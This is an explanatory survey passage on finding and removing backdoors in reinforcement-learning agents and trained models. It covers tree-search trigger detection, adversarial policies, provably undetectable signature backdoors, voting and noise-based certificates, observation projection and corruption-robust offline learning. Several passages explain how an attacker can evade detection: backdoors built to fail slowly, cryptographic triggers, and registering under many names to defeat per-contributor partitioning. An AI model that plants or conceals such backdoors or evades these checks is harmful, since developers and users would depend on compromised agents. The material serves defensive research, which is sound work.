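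An attacker who knows about PolicyCleanse can evade it by making the agent fail slowly, so that its total reward over 50 steps isn't low enough to be flagged. Guo and colleagues built such a backdoor for each of four games, and PolicyCleanse missed it every time. But the attack became much less effective. In three of the games, the triggered agent failed only slightly more often than an agent that saw no trigger.

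### Plan2Cleanse: searching a tree of moves

PolicyCleanse must train a neural network for every start. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces this training with Monte Carlo tree search, which Lee and colleagues had used to search for aircraft collisions. Each node in the tree is a state of the game, and each branch is a move by the opponent. The search adds one move at a time, simulates what follows, and uses the result to decide where to look next.

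A humanoid's move consists of 17 numbers, so the search can't list every possible move. Instead, it uses a sampling method that Kim, Lee and colleagues developed for robot planning in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Continuous Spaces Using Voronoi Optimistic Optimization* (2020). The method divides the space of moves into Voronoi cells, one for each move already tried at a node. Each cell contains every point closer to its move than to any other move tried at that node.

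With probability ω, the search explores by drawing a move from the whole space. Otherwise, it refines the best move so far by drawing another from that move's cell. To do this, it can draw random points until one lies closer to the best move than to any other move tried, so it never has to calculate the cells' boundaries. Older methods had to choose which dimension to cut next, which becomes difficult when there are many dimensions.

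After trying a move, the search updates the value of the moves that led there:

value of a move = −(agent's reward) + γ × (highest value found after it).

A high value is bad for the agent, so this rule passes the worst return found so far back up the tree.

In a small example game, the opponent makes two moves, each a number from 0 to 1, and the agent normally earns 1 per step. If the first move is between 0.6 and 0.8, the agent stumbles and earns 0.5. If the second move is then below 0.3, the agent falls and earns −10. A game's score is the agent's discounted reward with the sign flipped, so with γ = 0.9, a normal game scores −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. In this example, the search randomly fills in any move it hasn't chosen.

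| Expansion | First move | Second move | Agent's rewards | Value of the first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1, then 1 | −1.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5, then 1 | −1.4 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.5, then −10 | 8.5 |

The first expansion draws 0.2 because the search has nothing to refine yet. The second explores again and draws 0.7. The stumble makes 0.7 the better move. Its cell runs from 0.45, the midpoint between 0.2 and 0.7, to 1. The third expansion continues from 0.7 and tries 0.25 as the second move. The agent falls, and the value of 0.7 rises to −0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.5.

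Suppose the search next refines the first move and draws 0.3. This is closer to 0.2 than to 0.7, so the search discards it and draws again. It gets 0.76, and the cell of 0.7 now runs only from 0.45 to 0.73. As long as 0.7 remains the best move, later refinements will concentrate around it.

Averaging the two runs that began with 0.7 would give 3.55, and every harmless second move tried later would lower the average further. Keeping the highest value avoids this, but it suits a deterministic simulator, the case Kim and colleagues analysed. In a random simulator, a chance failure can look like the effect of a trigger. If an agent falls by chance in 1% of games, 300 repetitions of a harmless move have a 95% chance of including at least one fall. Plan2Cleanse therefore replays each candidate to check that it works reliably.

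The stumble also matters because without it, 0.7 and 0.2 would have scored the same after two expansions, leaving the search no basis for choosing 0.7 over 0.2.

### What the searches found

Chen and colleagues planted BackdooRL-style backdoors in racing robots and in an agent that controls a simulated mobile network. In the network, a malicious phone sends the trigger as a sequence of signal measurements. They built ten backdoored agents per environment and ran each search method from 500 random seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table gives the share of seeds for which each method found at least one working trigger. "Responsive" describes how often the trigger activates the backdoor.

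| Agent | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.030 | 0.609 | 0.997 |
| Ant | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.946 |
| Network, highly responsive | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Network, moderately responsive | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 |
| Network, least responsive | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

Random moves did almost as well as PolicyCleanse on the ant. Their success rate of 0.586 over 1,000 tries implies that roughly one random sequence in 1,100 worked, compared with one in 33,000 on the humanoid. The ant result is therefore weaker evidence of a search's ability to find rare triggers. Chen and colleagues suggest that random moves are more likely to hit the trigger on the ant because it has a smaller range of movement.

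The comparison also depends on the budget. PolicyCleanse's original paper reported about 80% on the humanoid with 3,000 episodes. A tester can also make up for a low success rate per start by using several starts. By the formula above, PolicyCleanse would need about 36 starts for a 99% chance of detecting the least responsive network backdoors, and Plan2Cleanse would need four. But these are averages, and PolicyCleanse's results varied so much between agents that it may have found almost nothing in some.

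On the humanoid, Plan2Cleanse used 46 simulator steps per trigger, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. On the ant, it used 384, compared with 1,296. The figure of 46 is surprisingly low, because it is fewer than five sequences of ten moves. It may be an average over all the triggers that a search found, including easy variations on the first.

The triggers it found were closer to the attacker's trigger than a clean agent's ordinary moves were, by about a third on the humanoid and a fifth on the ant, but they were not copies of it. This suggests that a backdoor responds to a range of similar sequences, so a search could succeed by finding any of them.

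Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent only at the end, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Detection stayed close to 1 for both robots. So the search doesn't seem to need a reward at every step, although other signals may have guided it, such as near-miss sequences that made the agent lose some of the time.

### Visible patches in Atari games

For Atari, Chen and colleagues changed the method considerably. They divide each frame into a grid of 49 squares, paint over one square at a time, and record whether the agent's action changes. If painting over exactly one of the squares changes the action, that square gets a vote. The square with the most votes is the suspected location of the trigger.

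With four different trigger patterns, between 70% and 94% of the votes went to the correct location. But one pattern received only 15 votes in 1,000 frames, 14 of them correct, while the leading square for a clean agent received 9. A tester who looked only at vote counts could easily confuse that result with a clean agent's. The test also needs frames that already contain the trigger, so it can't discover a patch that has never appeared.

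The table compares scores after each defence. Chen and colleagues ended each game of Pong after one point, so Pong scores range from −1 to 1. Gong and colleagues had also tried the "Projection" defence.

| Defence | Pong, with trigger | Pong, clean | Breakout, with trigger | Breakout, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 1.00 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Neural Cleanse | −0.04 | 0.87 | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| BIRD | 0.96 | 0.96 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
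| Projection | 0.97 | 0.97 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.95 | 1.00 | 20.5 | 22.9 |

When the trigger was present, Plan2Cleanse did about as well as BIRD and projection. It left normal play unchanged and needed no clean data. Chen and colleagues left SHINE out of the comparison because they couldn't reproduce its published results, even after corresponding with its first author. That makes SHINE's high scores on other Atari games less certain.

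### Repair by replanning

Plan2Cleanse works during deployment and doesn't retrain the agent. It checks whether the opponent's latest move falls in a Voronoi cell that the search marked as dangerous. If so, it simulates several hundred short continuations. One starts with the agent's own action, and the others add random noise to the agent's first few actions. The agent then takes the action that led to the highest simulated return.

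With the trigger present, the backdoored humanoid won 34.7% of its games. Replanning raised this to 53.3% and PolicyCleanse's retraining raised it to 39.7%, while a clean agent won 47.0%. Removing the backdoor can't by itself make the agent better than a clean one, so some of the gain must come from planning ahead. On the ant, retraining did better (40.3%) than replanning (31.3%).

Each replanned action takes about 2,000 simulator steps for the robots, 1,000 for Pong and 600 for Breakout. The network controller needs about 50, which took 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer. For a robot, the simulator has to run much faster than real time. The repair also covers only the triggers the search found, because the backdoor remains in the weights.

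### Failures that nobody planted

Even an unpoisoned agent can fail in response to a strange sequence of inputs. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to beat clean agents in some of the same robot games, using almost the same objective as PolicyCleanse.

In You Shall Not Pass, the trained opponent won 86% of games, while a normal opponent won 47%. The trained opponent lay on the ground in a contorted position, never standing up or trying to block the runner, and the runner fell over. When Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so seeing the opponent caused the failure. Opponents that moved randomly or stood still won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough.

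Even superhuman agents have such weaknesses. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked versions of KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any human. One opponent beat a version from December 2023 in 91% of games by getting it to give away two stones for no benefit. They also trained KataGo for nine rounds against successive attackers, but a new attacker then won 81% of games, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. Retraining against the sequences a search has found may therefore leave others that still work, whether or not anyone planted them.

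The backdoor papers report no such false alarms. Neither PolicyCleanse nor Plan2Cleanse found triggers in clean agents. In a further test with noisy rewards, Chen and colleagues recorded no false positives in 100,000 episodes.

Search effort probably explains much of the difference. Gleave and colleagues trained each opponent for 20 million steps. A Plan2Cleanse search of 1,000 episodes, with 10 moves each for the humanoid or 60 for the ant, covers only 10,000 to 60,000 steps. PolicyCleanse also gives its probing policy just 10 moves against a humanoid before it must stop, which rules out lying in the runner's path for a whole game. A planted trigger may be easier to find than an ordinary weakness because the attacker trained the agent to respond to it. But a tester who runs a larger search to catch rarer triggers should expect to find more ordinary weaknesses too.

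An agent's behaviour after the suspected trigger ends can help distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary weakness. A BackdooRL agent keeps taking actions that make it lose, whereas an agent with an ordinary weakness may recover. This comparison doesn't help if a robot has already fallen. A better test is to show the same inputs to an agent trained without the suspect data. If that agent also fails, the inputs are weak evidence of poisoning, though the developer still needs to fix the failure.

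Rewards can leave out some kinds of harm, so Chen and colleagues let testers define bad events, such as a fall or a lost connection. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use rewards and instead monitors the running agent for unusual action probabilities. It needs records of clean behaviour for comparison, which a developer who distrusts the whole log may not have. A greedy Q-network also doesn't produce action probabilities, so the tester would first have to derive them from the Q-values.

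### Adapting the search to a poisoned log

None of these agents learned by offline Q-learning. The robots and network controllers learned by imitation, and Chen and colleagues planted the Atari backdoors with SleeperNets, which attacks online training. The search needs only an agent that responds to inputs, so a tester could run it on a Q-network, though several parts would have to change.

A single agent has no opponent, so the search has to alter something else, which for a backdoor like BAFFLE's would be the agent's observations. The simulator would keep the true state s, show the network an altered observation s+δ, carry out the network's action in s, and record the true reward. The readings in an observation also need a common scale. Otherwise, a reading that runs from −100 to 100 would dominate one that runs from 0 to 1 in the distances that define the Voronoi cells.

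A standard Q-network has no memory beyond the current observation, which for Atari usually includes the last four frames. It therefore can't be triggered by a long sequence of moves, as BackdooRL's recurrent network can. The trigger takes effect at once but, as in the BAFFLE experiments, may do little damage unless it lasts. A tester could therefore choose one alteration and hold it for 20 steps. On Hopper, this would reduce the search from 220 numbers to at most 11.

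Even so, an unguided search would be slow. By the earlier estimate, random values match a three-reading trigger about once in 8,000 tries. There are 165 ways to choose three of Hopper's 11 readings, so guessing both the readings and their values succeeds about once in 1.3 million tries. The refining step can help only if a partly correct trigger lowers the return. A tester who assumes the attacker used median values, as Gong and colleagues did in their attack, has only 165 combinations to try, but an attacker who expects this can choose other values.

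The tester also has the Q-network, which Plan2Cleanse doesn't use. The tester can check the Q-values to see whether an altered observation changes the greedy action, and can skip the simulation if the action stays the same throughout a run.

False alarms would probably be more common than in the robot games, because a search that can set any sensor reading will also find ordinary adversarial perturbations. In the games, an opponent can produce only the observations its body allows. Limiting the search to plausible readings would reduce the number of false alarms.

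An agent can enter an error region among ordinary states without receiving false readings. Instead of choosing them, the search could choose starting positions and disturbances of the kinds used in adaptive stress testing, and it could start a new tree from any state the agent reaches. The agent could meet any failure found this way in normal use, whether or not someone had planted it.

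## What a search that finds nothing can establish

A search that finds nothing shows only that failures are rare among the kinds of inputs the tester tried. Unlike a search that finds a failure, it gives the developer no input to rerun.

Random test runs are the simplest case. If each independent run enters the error region with probability p, the chance that n runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The probability that n independent runs all miss an error region falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, where p is the probability that a single run enters it. For p = 0.0001, a tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of entering the region at least once, and about 46,000 for a 99% chance.

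After 30,000 clean runs, the developer can be 95% confident that p, the chance that a run enters an error region, is below 0.0001. A fleet of robots that makes a million runs a year could still average up to 100 entries in that time. This confidence also requires the tester to notice every entry. If only one entry in ten causes a visible failure, the same confidence takes 300,000 clean runs.

If the network enters the error region only when an attacker's trigger is present, p may be zero in ordinary tests, and then no number of clean runs is evidence against the backdoor. The tester has to alter the observations to look for it. Half-Cheetah's observations have 17 readings, and dividing the range of each into ten gives 10¹⁷ cells. Testing every cell once, at a million cells per second, would take about 3,200 years.

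A tester can test every trigger in a smaller class. There are 680 ways to choose three of the 17 readings and 1,000 combinations of values for each choice, which makes 680,000 triggers. Holding each one for 20 steps takes 13.6 million simulator steps, fewer than Gleave and colleagues used to train one opponent. If the agent never fails, the tester has ruled out three-reading triggers of this kind for the starting states used, provided that a backdoor responds to any value within a cell. UBA-ORL's six-reading triggers would require about 12 billion combinations.

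Guided searches need fewer tries, but they don't cover a class of triggers in this way, so their reliability has to be measured in trials on planted backdoors, such as those Chen and colleagues ran for Plan2Cleanse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are poisoned, and a search catches 90% of the poisoned agents and never flags a clean one. It will pass 910 agents, ten of them poisoned, so a pass lowers the probability of poisoning from 10% to about 1%. If the attacker has designed the backdoor to evade the search, and the search catches only 10% of the poisoned agents, a pass lowers the probability only to about 9%.

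### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better search methods can't solve this problem in general. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker who trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no efficient test will find.

One backdoor construction uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. In outline, the attacker builds a signature check into the model, which behaves normally unless small details of the input, such as the last digits of a loan amount, contain a valid signature. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor, and seeing other triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make a new one. This guarantee doesn't cover a tester who can read the weights.

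Another kind of backdoor is hard to detect even for a tester who has both the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the usual training algorithm on the usual data but tampers with the algorithm's random numbers. A tester would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe are intractable to tell the backdoored model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through randomly chosen wave functions and then trains a simple classifier on the results. They have a similar result for networks with one hidden layer.

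The proofs apply to tests that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Verification by splitting the input space is not limited to polynomial time, so it could in principle expose these backdoors, but it takes too long on large networks.

These results don't transfer directly to a poisoned log, because in that case the developer runs the training and draws the random numbers. An attacker who controls only the data can't write a signature check into the weights, and ordinary training would be unlikely to produce one from examples. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably not produce an undetectable backdoor, because statistical methods such as spectral signatures can detect its traces. Those methods did poorly on BAFFLE's agents, though, so a backdoor that is detectable in theory may still escape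 the available tests.

The results are more relevant to a developer who downloads a trained Q-network. If the network chooses from a short list of actions, its greedy policy is a classifier that assigns an action to each state, and the signature construction works on any classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that this backdoor can survive further gradient updates, so a little extra training wouldn't remove it. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes them.

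### Flagging a trigger when it arrives

A defender who can't find a trigger in advance may still be able to recognise it during use. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a normal function f from some class of functions.
2. A random draw from the distribution determines the trigger.
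3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share α of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and has to decide which.

The trigger has to be random because, in some classes, an attacker who chose it could make the two cases impossible to tell apart.

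The defender can sample the function's outputs on random inputs, use them to predict its output on the suspect input, and raise an alarm if the actual output differs. The accuracy of the prediction depends on the VC dimension of the function class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. With m − 1 samples, a known method predicts wrongly with probability at most VC/m. The samples must also miss the backdoor, and the probability that at least one hits it is at most (m − 1)α.

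Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the backdoor affects one input in a million. With 9,999 samples, each of these probabilities is about 1%, so the prediction is wrong at most about 2% of the time. Repeating the process and taking a majority vote lowers this error bound. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is 1 minus a constant times VC × α, or 50% if that is higher.

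The defender's samples rarely land in a small region, so they show how the function normally behaves. This makes a small region easier to flag in this game than a large one, even though it is harder to find by random search.

The guarantee is weak for deep networks. A network with millions of weights is likely to have a VC dimension in the millions or more, so the guarantee applies only if the backdoor affects less than one input in several million. The defender also has limited computing time. Christiano and colleagues proved that any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. But under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which covers essentially any calculation of manageable size. Large networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence can cover every possible network. An efficient defence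 might still exist for the networks that training tends to produce.

The game also differs from log poisoning. Its attacker may pick any function in the class, while someone who poisons a log gets whatever function the training produces. This could make a poisoned Q-network easier to defend than the theory suggests. But the game's attacker must accept a random trigger, while BAFFLE's attacker chooses one, which could make the network harder to defend.

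### Splitting the log and taking a vote

A developer can instead use a training method that limits the effect of false records. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) splits the log into parts, trains a separate policy on each part, and takes the action that receives the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to a part based only on that trajectory's contents, so adding or deleting a trajectory affects only one policy.

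Suppose that in some state 34 of 50 policies vote to brake, 11 to coast and 5 to accelerate. In the worst case, every corrupted policy switches from braking to coasting. After 11 switches, braking still wins by 23 votes to 22. After 12, coasting wins by 23 to 22. In general, the number of changes an action can withstand is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down,

with one vote subtracted from the margin first if the runner-up would win a tie. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. The braking decision therefore withstands 11 added trajectories but only five replaced ones.

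The same calculation works on a log that may already be poisoned. If the log differs from the clean one by at most 11 changes, training on the clean log would also have led to braking. The certificate can therefore rule out a planted error in that state, but not an ordinary one, because it doesn't show that braking is right.

Unlike most of the search methods, COPA has been tried on offline Q-networks. Wu and colleagues tested it with deep Q-learning and two variants on the Atari games Freeway and Breakout and on a motorway simulator called Highway. At most, an action withstood changes to about 0.02% of the 121,892 trajectories in the Freeway log and 0.01% of the 209,049 in the Breakout log, which is between 20 and 25 trajectories in each case. With fifty policies, the limit is 25 changes, however long the log is. Using more policies would raise the limit but leave less data for each.

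Votes are closest in what Wu and colleagues call bottleneck states, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Breakout, so they also tried adding up the votes over several recent states. In their illustration, six policies split three to three in the current state, so one corrupted policy could alter the action. Over the last seven states, the first action leads by 36 votes to 6. Each corrupted policy can switch up to seven votes, which changes the margin by up to 14. The lead of 30 therefore withstands two corrupted policies.

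Pooling the votes suits tasks where the right action rarely changes, like crossing the road in Freeway. In other tasks, it can make the agent slow to react. The table gives average returns for deep Q-learning without an attack.

| Task | One policy trained on the whole log | 50 policies, current state | 50 policies, last four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.00 | 10.95 | 11.65 |
| Breakout | 97.60 | 60.25 | 14.95 |
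| Highway | 28.90 | 29.05 | 13.43 |

The single policy's Breakout scores varied so much between runs that the loss from voting there is uncertain, but the loss from pooling four states is clear.

COPA can also compute a lower bound on the total reward by following every sequence of actions that a given number of changes could produce. The number of sequences grows so quickly that Wu and colleagues stopped after 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. The method also assumes a deterministic environment.

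Published attacks far exceed these limits. BAFFLE alters 10% of transitions at random, which would affect almost every trajectory in a log of long runs. A developer could get more protection by assigning each contributor's records to a single part of the log. The vote in the example would then withstand 11 malicious contributors, however many trajectories each supplied. Wu and colleagues didn't test this, and an attacker could evade this defense by registering under many names.

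### Adding noise during training

The multi-level certified defence of Liu and colleagues uses differential privacy, a technique for limiting the influence of any one record on a result. During training, the developer caps the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise to every update. The same log can then produce many different policies, and altering r records can change the probability of any outcome only by a limited amount:

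P(outcome, poisoned log) ≤ eᶜ × P(outcome, clean log) + q.

Here q is a small allowance, and c grows with r and shrinks as the developer adds more noise. The inequality also holds with the two logs swapped.

To certify an action, the developer trains 50 policies on the log and counts how many choose each action. Suppose 80% choose to brake and 15% to coast, and the changes can at most double or halve each share. Braking would still have at least 40% and coasting at most 30%, so the changes could not overturn the decision. If they could triple a share or cut it to a third, braking might fall to 27% while coasting rose to 45%, and the certificate would fail. The full method also allows for the error in estimating these shares from only 50 policies.

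A similar argument protects the average return. If the return lies between 0 and b and a clean log leads to an average of J, a poisoned log leads to at least

e⁻ᶜ × (J − bq).

With J = 80, b = 100, c = 0.5 and q = 0.001, the guaranteed return is about 48.5. Unlike COPA's reward bound, this one works for random environments and continuous actions.

The table compares the two defences for deep Q-learning. The last two columns give the number of altered trajectories that the agent's actions withstood, first as an average over the steps of a run and then at the most robust step.

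| Game and method | Return without attack | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 | 13 |
| Freeway, noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 66 |
| Freeway, noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 136 |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 | 25 |
| Breakout, noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 99 |
| Breakout, noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 117 |

Where the returns are similar, the highest number is four to five times COPA's. But the average on Breakout is only slightly higher, so most decisions there gained little. Noise also lowers performance, since agents trained without it scored 20.1 on Freeway and 385.4 on Breakout.

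According to the paper, the method keeps the loss of return on Freeway below 50% with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, whereas COPA could do so with only 0.008%. Comparing these percentages is misleading because COPA's figure probably refers to its original log, which was more than 100 times as long. The paper's Freeway log has 976 trajectories, and 0.008% of that is less than one. Counted in trajectories, the method tolerates about 70 poisoned ones and COPA about 10, which is still a large improvement.

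Real attacks did less damage than the guarantee allows. On Half-Cheetah, an IQL agent trained with noise earned 87.0 when its training data was clean. Reversing the rewards in 10% of trajectories lowered this to 68.5, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 48.8. With 20% reversed, the agent earned 61.0, and the guaranteed minimum was 23.2.

A guarantee on the average return can't rule out a small error region. If the guarantee allows the return to fall by half, it can still hold when a planted mistake lowers the return by 0.1%. Certificates for single actions are more useful, but each covers only a state that the developer has checked, so an observation containing the trigger has no certificate until somebody thinks to test it.

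### Removing the trigger from the observation

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the projection defence that Gong and colleagues tried against BAFFLE. The defender doesn't need to change the network or know the trigger. The defender runs the agent in an environment known to be free of triggers, records the states, and finds the directions in which they vary most, which span the "safe subspace". During use, the defender replaces each observation with the nearest point in that subspace.

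Suppose a robot has two readings that are always equal in normal operation, so the safe subspace is the line on which they match. The true state is (2, 2), and a trigger changes it to (3, 1). The nearest point on the line is (2, 2), so the projection removes the trigger. If a trigger instead changed the readings to (3, 3), the projection would leave them unchanged, because (3, 3) is already on the line.

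CS-GBA's trigger creates a mismatch of this kind by changing only one of the two readings. If the attacker changed (2, 2) to (5, 2), the projection would give (3.5, 3.5), which would remove the mismatch but leave the agent acting on a wrong estimate of its state. Zhao and colleagues did not test this defence, so it is unclear how much it would help.

Bharti and colleagues proved that the cleaned-up policy comes within a chosen distance β of the optimal return if the number of clean samples is on the order of

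D / ((1 − γ)⁴β²),

where D is the number of dimensions in a state. The bound is extremely sensitive to the discount factor. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the required samples by 10,000. In practice, far fewer may do. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the idea to controllers for mobile networks, used 2,048 clean states by default and reports full recovery with only eight.

The proof depends on the trigger lying entirely in directions outside the safe subspace. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) gives the supporting conditions. Clean states must vary only within fixed limits in those directions, and triggered states must stay bounded on average. The policy must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the observation can't change its output abruptly. A greedy Q-network may not meet that condition, because its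 action switches suddenly where two Q-values cross.

A trigger made of ordinary features breaks the projection defence's main assumption. The defence removed an artificial trigger, but it did not remove the missing brick that Vyas and colleagues used as a trigger in Breakout, because bricks also go missing in normal play. For the same reason, the projection can't protect against an error region made of ordinary states.

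### What no learner can guarantee

Every certificate assumes a limit on how many records the attacker has changed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked what the best possible algorithm could achieve under such a limit. They studied linear decision processes, in which the rewards and transitions are linear functions of d known features. If the attacker can alter a share α of the records and each run lasts H steps, no algorithm can guarantee a loss of return smaller than a constant times

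d × H × α.

This holds even if the attacker changes only rewards and the learner decides in advance how often the log should sample each action.

For a small task with a table of values, d is the number of state–action pairs. If there are 50 pairs, at least one must have 2% of the records or fewer. An attacker who can alter 1% of the log can falsify at least half of that pair's records by altering only those. With 100 pairs, the same attacker could falsify every record of the rarest one. The attack works for the same reason that five false records outweighed two true ones in the two-state task. More data doesn't help if the attacker can still alter the same share of the log.

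*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that gives less weight to records the learner is uncertain about. Its extra loss from corruption matches the known lower bound for linear processes, but the developer has to know the total amount of corruption in advance.

Zhang and colleagues proved that some knowledge of this kind is unavoidable when the log doesn't cover every action well. Take a choice between two actions. Action A makes up 1% of the log and has an average reward of 1, while action B makes up 99% and averages 0.5. There are two possible explanations:

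- The log is clean, and A is truly the better action.
- A is truly worth 0, and an attacker has rewritten every record of it.

The log looks the same whether it is clean or poisoned, so inspecting it can't show which it is. A learner that does well on all clean logs has to choose A, and it then loses 0.5 if the log is poisoned. A few trials of action A in a trustworthy simulator would distinguish the two cases. This is a strong argument for testing rarely logged actions even if the log looks normal.

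The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, and it describes the worst case. Certificates can still protect many states in a particular log, especially where many accurate records agree.

### Using certificates to direct a search

None of these papers uses certificates to direct a search, but we can infer how a developer might. The vote counts show which states an attack of a given size could have affected, and the developer could focus simulator tests on those states.

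The vote counts also show which wrong actions a given number of switched votes can produce. In the example with 34 votes to brake, 11 to coast and 5 to accelerate, it takes 12 switched votes to make coasting win and 15 to make accelerating win. If coasting is harmless in that state and accelerating is dangerous, up to 14 switched votes can't put the state in the error region. Wu and colleagues calculate the set of possible actions this way for their reward bound.

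Suppose the developer has assigned each contributor to one part of the log and believes at most five are malicious. The state above needs no test for planted errors. In another state, the vote might be 26 to brake, 23 to coast and 1 to accelerate. Two switched votes could make coasting win, but five couldn't make accelerating win. The tester would therefore start a simulation there, force the agent to coast, and compare the return with that from braking. If the difference is below the chosen margin ε, the tester can move on.

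The certificates cover only the voting policy, not a single Q-network trained on the whole log, but the tester can use the vote as a reference for that network. If the network chooses a different action from one that the vote certifies against five malicious contributors, the disagreement is worth investigating. It might come from poisoning or from the different amounts of training data.

Votes could also help in a search for triggers. If one contributor has planted a backdoor, only the policy trained on that contributor's part of the data should have learned it. A tester could try altered observations and look for any that make one policy vote differently from the other 49. Comparing votes is much quicker than simulating a run, so the tester could try many more observations, though the right one would be no easier to guess.

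Some alarms would be false because, as Wu and colleagues point out, policies may disagree when a state is difficult as well as when the log is poisoned. Rarely logged states would probably produce many close votes even with a clean log, but the tester can't safely skip them because they are also where an attacker needs the fewest false records.
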